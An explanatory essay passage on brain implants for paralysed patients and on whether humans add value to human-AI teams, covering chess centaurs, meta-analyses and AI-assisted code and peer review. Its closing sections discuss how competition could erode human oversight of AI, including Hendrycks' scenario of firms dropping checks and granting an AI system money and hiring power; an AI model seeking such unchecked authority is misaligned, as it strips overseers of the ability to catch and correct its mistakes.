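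In one experiment, Neuralink engineers adapted a model trained on one participant for use by another, changing only 1 per cent of its internal settings. The adapted model outperformed the decoder the second participant had been using, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. People's motor signals seem to have enough in common for some of what a model learns from one person to carry over to another, as with the forearm signals that Meta's wristband reads.

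In August 2024 Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that data rates would climb to 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and that "maybe if five years from now, we might be at a megabit". ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the best rate at about that time as 9.51 bits a second. The record has since risen by 19 per cent. It would have to rise another 88,000-fold to reach a megabit a second by August 2029.

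Noland Arbaugh, the company's first participant, scored 9.51 when only about 15 per cent of his electrodes, perhaps 150, were still active. That was within a fifth of the 2026 record. This fits the view that adding electrodes soon stops increasing how much a user can express, but it doesn't prove it, because the task itself may limit scores. However good the implant is, the user has to see which square has lit up before choosing it.

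On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it begin LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by then. A pivotal trial is meant to give a regulator its main evidence on whether a device is safe and effective. Neuralink's implant remains experimental, and permission to run the trial does not allow the company to sell it. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that LINK will take a limited number of people with ALS. The trial will test whether they can control digital devices in ways that make them more independent, and whether the implant stays safe and reliable over the long term.

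### Speech from four people

Speech decoding has improved quickly, though the peer-reviewed evidence rests on very few people. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) reported the first successful decoding from a large vocabulary, in one person with ALS. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues then studied words that people only imagined saying, in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025). Their four participants include the person from the 2023 paper and the man Card and colleagues followed, so the table below describes at most four people.

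| Paper | People | Kind of speech | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* | 1 | attempted | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| The same | 1 | attempted | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Kunz and colleagues | 3 | imagined | 50 | not given | 14–33% |
| The same | 2 | imagined | 125,000 | not given | 26–54% |
| Card and colleagues | 1 | attempted aloud | 125,000 | 30.6 | under 1% |
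| The same | 1 | mouthed silently | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |

Card and colleagues report a speed of 56 words a minute and more than 99 per cent of words correct, but the participant did not achieve both at once. The accuracy comes from tests in which he read sentences aloud from a screen at about 31 words a minute. Mouthing the words silently was faster and less tiring but produced more errors. He averaged 56 words a minute in ordinary use, where the decoder got 53 per cent of his sentences exactly right. He corrected another 13 per cent himself and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct, leaving about 8 per cent wrong.

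For him this was still a large gain. Before the implant he could communicate 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter, or 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. He now speaks about eight times faster, at roughly a third of the speed of normal conversation, which is about 160 words a minute. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job.

Other implants restore typing or speech. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes typing by attempted finger movements at up to 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The software matches each movement to a letter on an ordinary QWERTY keyboard, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Another implant gave a man with ALS a voice with almost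 no delay. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* reports that he can stress a word, raise his tone for a question, and sing, all of which would be lost with a decoder that produces only text.

### What imagined speech adds

Trying to speak is tiring for someone who is nearly paralysed, and breath control slows it down. Kunz and colleagues found that imagined words produce a similar but weaker pattern in the motor cortex than attempted ones. The similarity allows a computer to decode imagined words, and the weaker signal is probably part of the reason it makes more mistakes with them. The participants preferred imagining words because it took less effort and they didn't have to make sounds or facial expressions.

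Imagined speech could also be faster. Willett (2025), one of the researchers on the inner-speech paper, showed the German Ethics Council slides that include a result of 146 words a minute. That is close to normal conversation, but 29 per cent of the words were wrong and the vocabulary was only 50 words. If all 50 were equally likely and the decoder made no mistakes, 2.4 words a second at 5.6 bits each would be nearly 14 bits a second, so the true rate must be lower. The result is very promising for someone who can't speak, but it shows no sign of the fast inner stream that Musk's argument needs.

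The researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told how, and the decoded numbers tended to rise during the count. When participants thought freely, for instance about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. Decoding would have to be much better for the test that could settle the matter, which is reading a memorised deck of cards from someone's head at high speed.

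Even the limited success with counting supports Jiang's worry that a decoder might pick up words its user never meant to send. To prevent this, the researchers trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat imagined sentences as silence, which worked well on recorded data. They also tested an imagined password that switches the decoder on, which the system handled correctly 98.75 per cent of the time in tests with one participant.

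### Two hundred bits a second from a sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate than any of these, measured in sheep. Researchers played the animals sequences of tones, and software guessed the tones from activity in their auditory cortex. Allowing for wrong guesses, the rate exceeded 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and 100 bits a second with a delay of 11 milliseconds.

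For a demonstration, Paradromics assigned five tones to each letter, so that text appeared on a screen at the pace of a skilled reader. The researchers chose the text and the sheep only heard it as tones, so a microphone beside the animal could have relayed the same message. Paradromics describes its rate as 10 to 20 times higher than those in clinical trials by Neuralink and BrainGate, the research programme behind the speech papers above. But this compares a sheep hearing tones with people who had to decide on an action and carry it out.

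The benchmark still lets engineers test the hardware without waiting years for a clinical trial. It also accounts for delay, which can ruin a conversation or a video game even when the bit rate is high. If the implant captured less information than speech contains, no decoder could recover the rest. The company has begun its first human study, whose results should be much more relevant to Musk's claim.

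### Writing into the brain

The evidence is thinnest for devices that send information into the brain. Deep brain stimulators have been used to treat Parkinson's disease for decades, but their pulses calm a faulty circuit and don't convey information. Researchers have also stimulated the cortex to give people a sense of touch from a robotic hand, and stimulated memory areas in epilepsy patients to test whether this improved their memory. These were small experiments on patients, and none came close to giving anyone knowledge they hadn't learned.

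The most ambitious commercial project is Neuralink's Blindsight, which is meant to produce vision by stimulating the visual cortex directly, so it could help people whose eyes or optic nerves don't work. In September 2024 the FDA gave Blindsight "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a review but doesn't authorise anything. Neurotech Reports describes a 1,680-channel chip for the device and says the company hoped to implant a first person within about a year. The French site Tesla Mag, which tracks Neuralink's announcements, found no date for a human trial as of 30 October 2026.

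Even if Blindsight works, its vision will probably be much coarser at first than a healthy eye's. A single eye has 6 million cones, while the chip has 1,680 channels, and stimulating one spot on the visual cortex tends to produce only a dot of light. Someone who can't see at all might value that greatly, but a sighted person would have little reason to want it.

### Getting in without deep electrodes

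Large numbers of healthy people would be much more likely to use these devices if the electrodes didn't have to go into the brain. One option is to lay them on its surface. ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026) reports that the Layer 7 implant let three people steer a cursor after about 20 minutes of training. In a later analysis, the decoder chose the correct direction out of four up to 84 per cent of the time. Surface electrodes tend to give a steadier signal than ones inside the cortex, but they record less detail because each picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

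Sensors outside the head lose still more. Meta trained Brain2Qwerty v2 on recordings from nine volunteers, who each typed for ten hours while a scanner measured the weak magnetic fields of their brains. The recordings covered about 22,000 sentences, and Meta also fine-tuned language models on them so that context could help fill gaps in the decoded text. The method needs no surgery, but the scanner is far too bulky to carry, and the volunteers were typing by hand, so the keyboard had already recorded the text.

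Merge Labs hopes to avoid this trade-off. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes its plan to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", exchange information through methods such as ultrasound, and keep implants out of brain tissue. The company grew out of Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that built an ultrasound device to image the brain. Ultrasound reaches deeper than electrodes and covers more of the brain, but it normally detects brain activity only through changes in blood flow. These changes lag the neurons' activity by a second or more, a delay far too long for moving a cursor.

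The molecules are presumably meant to solve this. If neurons contained proteins that responded differently to sound whenever the cell fired, ultrasound could detect the firing directly. The obvious way to add these proteins is gene therapy, in which a harmless virus gives cells the instructions for making them. So a device without electrodes may still require a lasting change to the user's neurons, and regulators would want strong evidence of safety before allowing that in healthy people.

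OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), published on 15 January, announced that OpenAI would join the seed round and work with the company on AI models. It promises "much higher bandwidth" than existing interfaces but gives no measurements. OpenAI also expects AI to work out what users intend from "limited and noisy signals". This could make a weak sensor much more useful, but users would have more to check when the AI has to guess more. Altman helped to found Merge in a personal capacity, so OpenAI's investment is weak evidence of what an independent investor would think of the plan.

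### Surgery, scars and wear

For now the best performance requires brain surgery, with some risk of bleeding and infection. In the BrainGate system, cables also pass through the skin to connectors fixed to the skull, and a carer has to attach the equipment every day. Neuralink's implant has no such cables. The company says it has seen no serious adverse events related to the device, according to Tesla Mag. This is encouraging, but 21 people, many of them recent recipients, are too few to reveal a rare complication or one that takes ten years to appear.

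Electrodes are also hard to maintain in the brain, which is soft and moves slightly inside the skull. Brain cells react to a foreign object by forming scar tissue, which can separate the electrode from the neurons it records. Arbaugh lost most of his signal when threads pulled out of his cortex in the weeks after his surgery. Neuralink changed its methods and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, but it still lists keeping the threads in place as something to improve. In June 2026, its surgeons for the first time inserted threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, instead of cutting it open, which should make the operation less invasive.

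How long an implant lasts varies widely. In the man Card and colleagues followed, more than 90 per cent of electrodes on each array could still detect spikes after 19 months. In *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026) tracked electrodes on the surface of one person's brain for 25 months. The longest case, described in the review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, is a person with ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years, though that device let the user do little more than click.

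Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* reports more than four years of stable recordings in two sheep. It also describes the working life of the Utah array, the type of electrode used in the BrainGate studies, as highly variable, though Paradromics sells a competing design. A variable lifespan would be a problem for anyone who wanted a permanent implant. Someone who got one at 30 would need it to work for about 50 years, or would face further operations to replace it.

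### Patients and healthy users

A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks, because the alternative can be communicating a few words a minute through an interpreter. All the implants described here are meant to restore abilities lost to illness or injury, such as speech, sight or the use of a computer. None of the studies tested whether an implant made a healthy person remember more, reason better or learn faster, so they provide no direct evidence of augmentation.

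Results so far give some idea of what a healthy buyer would get today. Neuralink's best cursor rate is 11.32 bits a second, against 8 to 10 for a hand on a mouse, and many mouse users could probably make up part of that difference with practice. The speech implant that raised one man from 6.8 words a minute to 56 would slow a healthy buyer to about a third of their normal speaking speed.

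## What the human part adds as the machine part improves

Engineers may one day build implants good enough that healthy people would want them, but the machine half of the hybrid would still keep improving while the brain stayed roughly as it is. Advocates of merging humans with machines acknowledge this, often citing larger numbers than their critics do.

### A shrinking share

In a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that by 2100 the part of our minds that runs on machines will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than an unaided human brain. On the book's website, he gives 2045 as the date of the Singularity, the point after which unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. He expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today.

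Critics only have to do the division. Suppose that the brain and the machine part start out equal, and that the machine part doubles in capacity every year. After *t* years the brain's share of the whole is

1 / (1 + 2ᵗ)

The brain's share is a third after one year, 3 per cent after five, about 0.1 per cent after ten and one part in a million after twenty. Enhancing the brain delays this decline but doesn't stop it. If some treatment multiplied the brain's capacity by *k*, its share would follow the same curve log₂ *k* years later. A tenfold improvement, which nobody knows how to achieve, would therefore delay the decline by about 3.3 years. To keep its share, the brain's capacity would have to double every year as well.

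The yearly doubling is only an illustration, and slower growth would just take longer to reach the same end point. The bigger weakness is that the sum counts capacity, so the optimist's reply about the rudder still applies. The cerebellum, for example, holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one have learned to walk and talk, though clumsily. To measure what a part contributes, we have to remove it and see how much worse the whole performs.

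### The slowest part of the job

A second version of the argument looks at time instead of capacity. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. For a hybrid, his law can be written as

time = s/b + (1 − s)/m

where *s* is the share of the work left to the human, *b* is how many times faster an implant makes the human, and *m* is how many times faster the machine does the rest. The time is a fraction of what an unaided person would need for the whole job.

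Suppose a job would take one person 100 hours, and a machine a thousand times faster does 95 hours' worth of it in just under six minutes. The person still needs five hours for the rest, so the hybrid is only about 20 times faster than the person alone, and an infinitely fast machine would hardly improve on that. If an implant made the person ten times faster, the human part would take half an hour and the hybrid would be about 168 times faster than the person alone without the implant. If the same machine could do the whole job, it would finish in six minutes, 1,000 times faster.

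| Share left to the human | Speed-up, unaided human | Speed-up, tenfold implant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 168 |
| 1% | 91 | 503 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 910 |

The table partly supports the optimistic view, since a hybrid that needs its human for only a thousandth of the work runs half as fast as the machine alone. But a tenfold implant helps much less in the bottom row than in the top one, so it makes a great difference only while people still do a substantial part of the job.

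That assumption is also very generous. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits a second is at most 1.4 times the speed the company reports for people using a mouse. Even if the person spent all five of her hours clicking and none thinking about where to click, an implant that much faster than a mouse would raise the hybrid's speed-up from 20 to about 27.

Amdahl's law leaves out the possibility that more people could share the human work, which would shorten the wait if the work divides easily. The comparison with the machine alone also assumes that the machine can do the last 5 per cent. If it can't, it will never finish the job without a person, however fast it does the other 95 per cent.

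### What the person contributes

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. He asks what the human would contribute to a human-machine hybrid. If the human would contribute nothing, a better implant only speeds up a part the system doesn't need.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* compares a person who controls ten computers at once by thought with an AI that controls a million computers ten thousand times faster, which gives the AI a billionfold advantage. The comparison is decisive if both are doing the same thing, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume. An optimist should reject that assumption and argue that the person keeps her value as long as she does something the machine can't.

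Economists such as David Autor have long argued that automation replaces some tasks and increases demand for complementary ones, especially those that need judgement. This argument from complementarity can hold even if machines are better than people on average. People only have to be right in some of the cases where the machine is wrong, and someone has to be able to tell which cases those are.

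Suppose an AI answers 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 700 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will be right on 70 of the 100 questions that the AI gets wrong, so a team that always knew which answer to trust would score 970. But she will also be wrong on 270 of the questions that the AI gets right. When they disagree, she is therefore right only about one time in five, and if she always overrules the AI, the team will score 700, the same as she would alone.

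If the AI improves to 990 correct answers while she stays the same, she can still correct seven of its ten mistakes, but she will also disagree with it in 297 cases where she is wrong. She is right in about one disagreement in 43. Unless she can tell which disagreements those are, for example because they involve a kind of question she knows well, she would do better to accept the AI's answer every time.

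The human stops adding value when she can no longer recognise the machine's remaining mistakes, or when looking for them takes more effort than correcting them is worth. This can happen long after the machine has become better than her on average, and it can also happen while the machine still makes mistakes she could have corrected.

### Chess teams from 1998 to 2026

Chess has tested what humans add to machines for longer than any other field. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following June, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men could consult a computer. According to the player who posts as Ozymandias (2019), they could use either a database or a chess engine (a program that analyses positions), but not both. Later events let players use any help they liked. A human and computer playing together became known as a centaur.

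The most famous centaur victory came in June 2005, in the first of eight freestyle tournaments with sponsors in Abu Dhabi. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, roughly a thousand points below a strong grandmaster. They used three computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. The introduction to their own account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, says Stephen had a master's degree in statistics. Two Hydra machines, running on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, went out before the quarter-finals, which ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called the shocker of the event.

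Kasparov (2010) noted in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that a $50 program would by then crush most grandmasters. He still drew a hopeful lesson from amateurs who played with computers, in a passage that HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone." The amateurs' skill at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions made up for their weaker understanding of chess.

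Centaurs did have a lead over engines in those years, but its size depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study from about 2013, compared 850 freestyle performances with a similar number by engines playing alone between 2005 and 2008, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'.

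By 2014 the lead had become small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, a report by the tournament director (Nickel, 2014), describes an event in which 30 players could choose each round whether to play as centaurs or leave everything to an engine. After 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs led the engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. They won 20 of those 24 games with White, where preparing a good opening helps most. With Black they scored only about 44 per cent. One private engine, running on very powerful hardware, had broken even against the centaurs over 30 games.

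Nickel also listed the human's advantages and drawbacks. People chose better long-term plans, compared engines that gave conflicting results, and exploited known weaknesses in the opponent's program. But they lost time operating the software and sometimes made mistakes with it, and interrupting an engine could keep it from finding the best move.

Nickel describes one player, Erdogan Günes, who had a chance to attack his opponent's king. Several engines rated the attack as no better than a draw, so Günes traded queens and drew. Later tests showed that the attack was winning. One engine took about three minutes to find it, and another took 80 minutes to begin to prefer the move. Nickel concluded that Günes had trusted the engines too much. A human was supposed to help in cases like this, and Günes's opponent noticed the move while Günes was still thinking.

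That July the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played Stockfish 5 with help from an old engine, Rybka 3. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, he says he expected a significant advantage in the opening because Stockfish had no stored opening moves. By move 15 he understood how wrong he had been, and he lost the first game. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best team of human and engine came third.

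Correspondence players, who have days for each move and may use engines, now hardly ever beat each other. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points. In the 34th final, which began in December 2024, 54 per cent of the games had finished by the time of Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), and all of them were draws. All the finalists can use engines, so this doesn't show whether a person makes an engine worse. But if some people still added much more than others, they would probably win an occasional game.

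The record partly supports both sides. Human-machine teams still outperformed machines alone 17 years after a machine had beaten the best human, so people can keep adding something long after machines surpass them. But that advantage eventually disappeared, in a game with fixed rules where players saw every result within hours and had strong reasons to learn.

### A hundred experiments before 2024

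Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the results are not a guide to current AI. They converted 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

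| What they compared | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

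AI made people better at the tasks, but on average the teams did worse than the stronger partner would have done alone. As the last two rows show, teams gained where the human was the stronger partner and lost where the AI was. As AI improves, it becomes the stronger partner on more tasks.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and her colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. They suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was to identify birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per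 cent.

If the partners' mistakes were unrelated, at least one partner would have been right on about 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds, so both teams could have scored well above their better member. The bird team achieved most of that possible gain, while the hotel review team scored lower than the AI alone.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. A typical study lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, teams scored slightly above the better partner working alone (*g* = 0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure is clearly different from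 zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with scores of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

This objection is reasonable and fits what happened in chess, where centaurs got constant feedback. The evidence for it is still weak, because Berger and colleagues compared different studies, none of which varied feedback on purpose. In three studies with data on each trial, they also found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to go on. That would stop a person from lowering the team's performance. But someone who has learned to agree with the AI adds nothing to its answers, so feedback would also have to teach people when to disagree.

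### Reviewing science with AI

More recent evidence comes from peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers before publication. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers often raised points that the humans had missed, and 81.8 per cent of those points were correct. Two human reviewers made the same criticism 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI, so replacing one human reviewer with an AI would leave a panel nearly as varied.

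More was lost when AI replaced the whole panel. Three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that the human panel had picked out, but made only 46.3 per cent of the same specific criticisms. AI reviewers also repeated each other far more often, in 20.9 per cent of comparisons. Human and AI reviewers seem to complement each other, since they notice different problems. Their strengths are easier to combine here than in the hotel experiment, because an editor can pass on both lists of criticisms without first deciding whose judgement is better. The final decision on the paper is harder to share.

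*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the authors and committee members who responded, 53.9 per cent found the AI reviews useful. But 49.4 per cent thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8 per cent said that it had changed their view of a paper. These answers are opinions, and some respondents may have overrated what a human would have noticed.

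### When code arrives faster than people can check it

Experiments usually give people enough time to consider each answer, but workplaces may not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally checks before they go in.

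The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of them. AI caused only part of the increase. In their main estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, the researchers found that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. They also tested whether people had merely split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

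Checking did not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company closed most of the gap with automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

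Because the total number of pull requests more than tripled, these percentages understate the change. By rough arithmetic, about nine times as many pull requests went through without any human looking at them. The number that got written comments rose by about two thirds, but only by a tenth per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

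This is an example of Amdahl's law. A firm slowed down by human review can make its reviewers faster or give them a smaller share of the work. This firm had no way to make careful reading much faster, so it mostly reduced the human share. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance, though they did not need more rounds of revision.

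It is less clear what the company lost. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the human reviews had added little. But these measures can miss defects that surface slowly, and He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They studied one firm that set no limit on its spending on AI tools, and they call their estimates an upper bound on what others should expect. They also didn't compare developers using AI with AI working alone, so the study shows that AI made developers more productive but not how much the developers still contributed.

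Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects the same in scientific publishing, with AI both writing and reviewing papers, because AI produces text faster than people can read it. He offers no data for this forecast, but the peer-review results suggest that an all-AI panel would miss many of the criticisms that people now make.

### The link or the judgement

A faster interface would help these teams if people knew the right answer but couldn't convey it quickly enough, or if they needed information faster than a screen could deliver it. Neither was the problem in the hotel experiment. Calling a review real or fake takes one bit, so a participant who judges 30 reviews in a session has to express 30 bits, which takes three seconds at the rate Zheng and Meister estimate. Participants spent the rest of the session reading and deciding, so an implant that sent their answers instantly would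 not have made those answers more accurate.

In chess an implant could have helped more. The 2014 centaurs lost time entering their moves by hand, while an engine playing alone kept all of the 15 seconds it gained with each move. A direct link would have saved some of that time and prevented some mouse slips, and because the two sides were so close, it might have been worth a few points. It would not have saved Günes, who could already see what his engines recommended but had no reason to doubt them.

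Code review falls somewhere in between. A reviewer has to take in a good deal of information, but a faster connection would save her little time, because 61 lines fit on a screen or two and her eyes can cover them in seconds. The slow part is working out what the code does and what could go wrong when it runs with everything else. To help much, an implant would have to speed up that understanding or write it into her memory, which is difficult because of how brains store knowledge.

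A person's judgement can be put to better use without any new device. Berger and colleagues note that gains are well documented when people and AI judge a case separately and software combines their answers. The software can learn from past cases how much weight to give each partner on each kind of question, which the people judging hotel reviews failed to do for themselves. It needs only the person's answer and perhaps how sure they are, a few bits that they can type. But to stay useful in this way, the person has to give up some control, because the software makes the final decision.

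On this evidence, human-AI teams still have an advantage where the person is the stronger partner, where human and AI contributions add together instead of competing, and perhaps where people find out quickly whether they were right. People may also add something by setting the aims of the work, but the aims were fixed in advance in these experiments, so they can't test this. None of these advantages depends much on the speed of the connection between person and machine.

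Serruya's second thinking system, or Kurzweil's extra layers of cortex, would be a different kind of device, because it would try to improve the judgement itself. Nobody has built one. If someone does, researchers could repeat the comparison that freestyle chess made possible. They would give the same problems to the hybrid and to its machine part alone, and see whether the hybrid scores higher.

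## Whether competition would remove the human part

Even if a hybrid performed no better than its machine part alone, many people would still want to keep a human involved, out of caution or loyalty. According to the selection argument, these preferences would not protect the human part for long where firms, armies or states compete.

### How the human part could shrink

The argument starts from the fact that firms differ in how much they leave to people. When a shipping line's owner approves every large change, waiting for her takes time and the staff who brief her cost money, so a rival that lets its software run alone can charge less and respond sooner. The rival wins customers and investors and grows faster, and other lines copy it. If this continues long enough, people make few of the industry's decisions, even if no manager wanted that result.

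Suppose that human-reliant firms hold a share *x* of the market and that their yearly growth rate is lower than the other firms' by *s*. Their share then changes at the rate

dx/dt = −s · x(1 − x)

This is a simple form of the replicator equation, which biologists use for types that reproduce at different rates. Solving it gives

x/(1 − x) = x₀/(1 − x₀) · e^(−st)

where x₀ is the share at the start and *t* is the time in years. With equal shares at the start and a disadvantage of 5 percentage points a year, *st* is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 after 50 years. The ratio of human-reliant firms to the others has then fallen from 1 to e^(−2.5), or 0.082, which means a share of about 8 per cent. A disadvantage of 50 points leaves the same share after only 5 years.

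| Growth disadvantage per year | Share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 49% | 48% | 38% |
| 5 points | 44% | 38% | 8% |
| 50 points | 8% | 0.7% | practically none |

Nobody has measured *s* for firms that differ only in how much they rely on people, so we can't use the table to predict how fast this would happen. In the table, society has generations to react if the gap is one point, but only a few years if it is 50 points.

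Removing people may also fail to speed a firm's growth, or could even slow it, because a person who catches mistakes saves the firm money. Suppose dropping a human check lets a firm grow 2 percentage points faster each year but brings a 1 per cent annual risk of ruin. As a group, firms without the check would still gain on the others by about a point a year. If the risk were 3 per cent, they would lose ground instead. People who still catch expensive mistakes would therefore keep their roles. But this calculation includes only the firm's own losses. If its mistakes mostly hurt other people and nobody makes it pay for the harm, competition can remove a check that society needs.

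### From merged minds to whole societies

Nick Bostrom applied the idea to minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined people handing over more and more of their mental skills to outside modules that work better but aren't conscious, until nobody is left who experiences anything. People who adopted the modules would outcompete those who refused. He also feared that competition could wear away humour, love and literature, which evolution favoured in our ancestors but which might be a waste of time among minds that run as software. So the human part could disappear even after a successful merger.

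*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), discusses this worry in its review of plans to merge with machines. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) They note that the speed of the biological part would limit a partly biological mind. Uploads would escape that limit, but selection would act on them too. The economist Robin Hanson expects employers to copy uploads who work well and agree to be copied, so that eventually most uploads would be ones who don't mind being copied, or even deleted, as long as another copy survives. Sotala and Yampolskiy still list merging with machines among the more promising medium-term options. They expect AI to outperform uploads eventually, but uploads might help control it until then.

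In a more general treatment, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that evolution needs no genes. It needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems are likely to meet all three, since companies adapt them to different tasks, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever works. Hendrycks bases this on the Price equation, which in one common form reads

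Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is any trait, *w* is the factor by which its carrier multiplies or grows, and a bar marks an average. If *z* is the share of decisions a firm leaves to people, the first term covers competition between firms and the second covers changes within firms.

The second term, change within firms, matters a great deal for hybrids. Take two firms of equal size. One leaves 20 per cent of its decisions to people and grows by 3 per cent in a year, while the other leaves 10 per cent and grows by 8 per cent. If neither firm changes its human share, the average share, weighted by size, falls from 15 per cent to about 14.9. If each firm also cuts its human share by one percentage point, the average falls to about 13.9, and nearly all of the decline comes from those cuts. The software company that He and colleagues followed reduced human review by changing how it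 worked, and no rival had to take its business for that to happen. The human part can therefore shrink much faster than market shares change.

Hendrycks describes how a company might gradually remove human oversight of an AI system. At first, overseers check its work carefully. After months or years in which they correct nothing, the company drops the checks to save time. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and perhaps gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. But a clean record can hide many mistakes. If 1,000 checks find none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a firm that makes 100,000 decisions a year would make about 300 mistakes.

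He also considers whether people would stay because mixed groups make better decisions. He grants that this may well be true at first, but he thinks that once AI is better at everything, a human-AI group would resemble a jury of adults and toddlers. The comparison assumes that the gap in ability has already become that wide. In the peer-review study, the all-AI panel missed many of the human panel's criticisms, which suggests that it has not.

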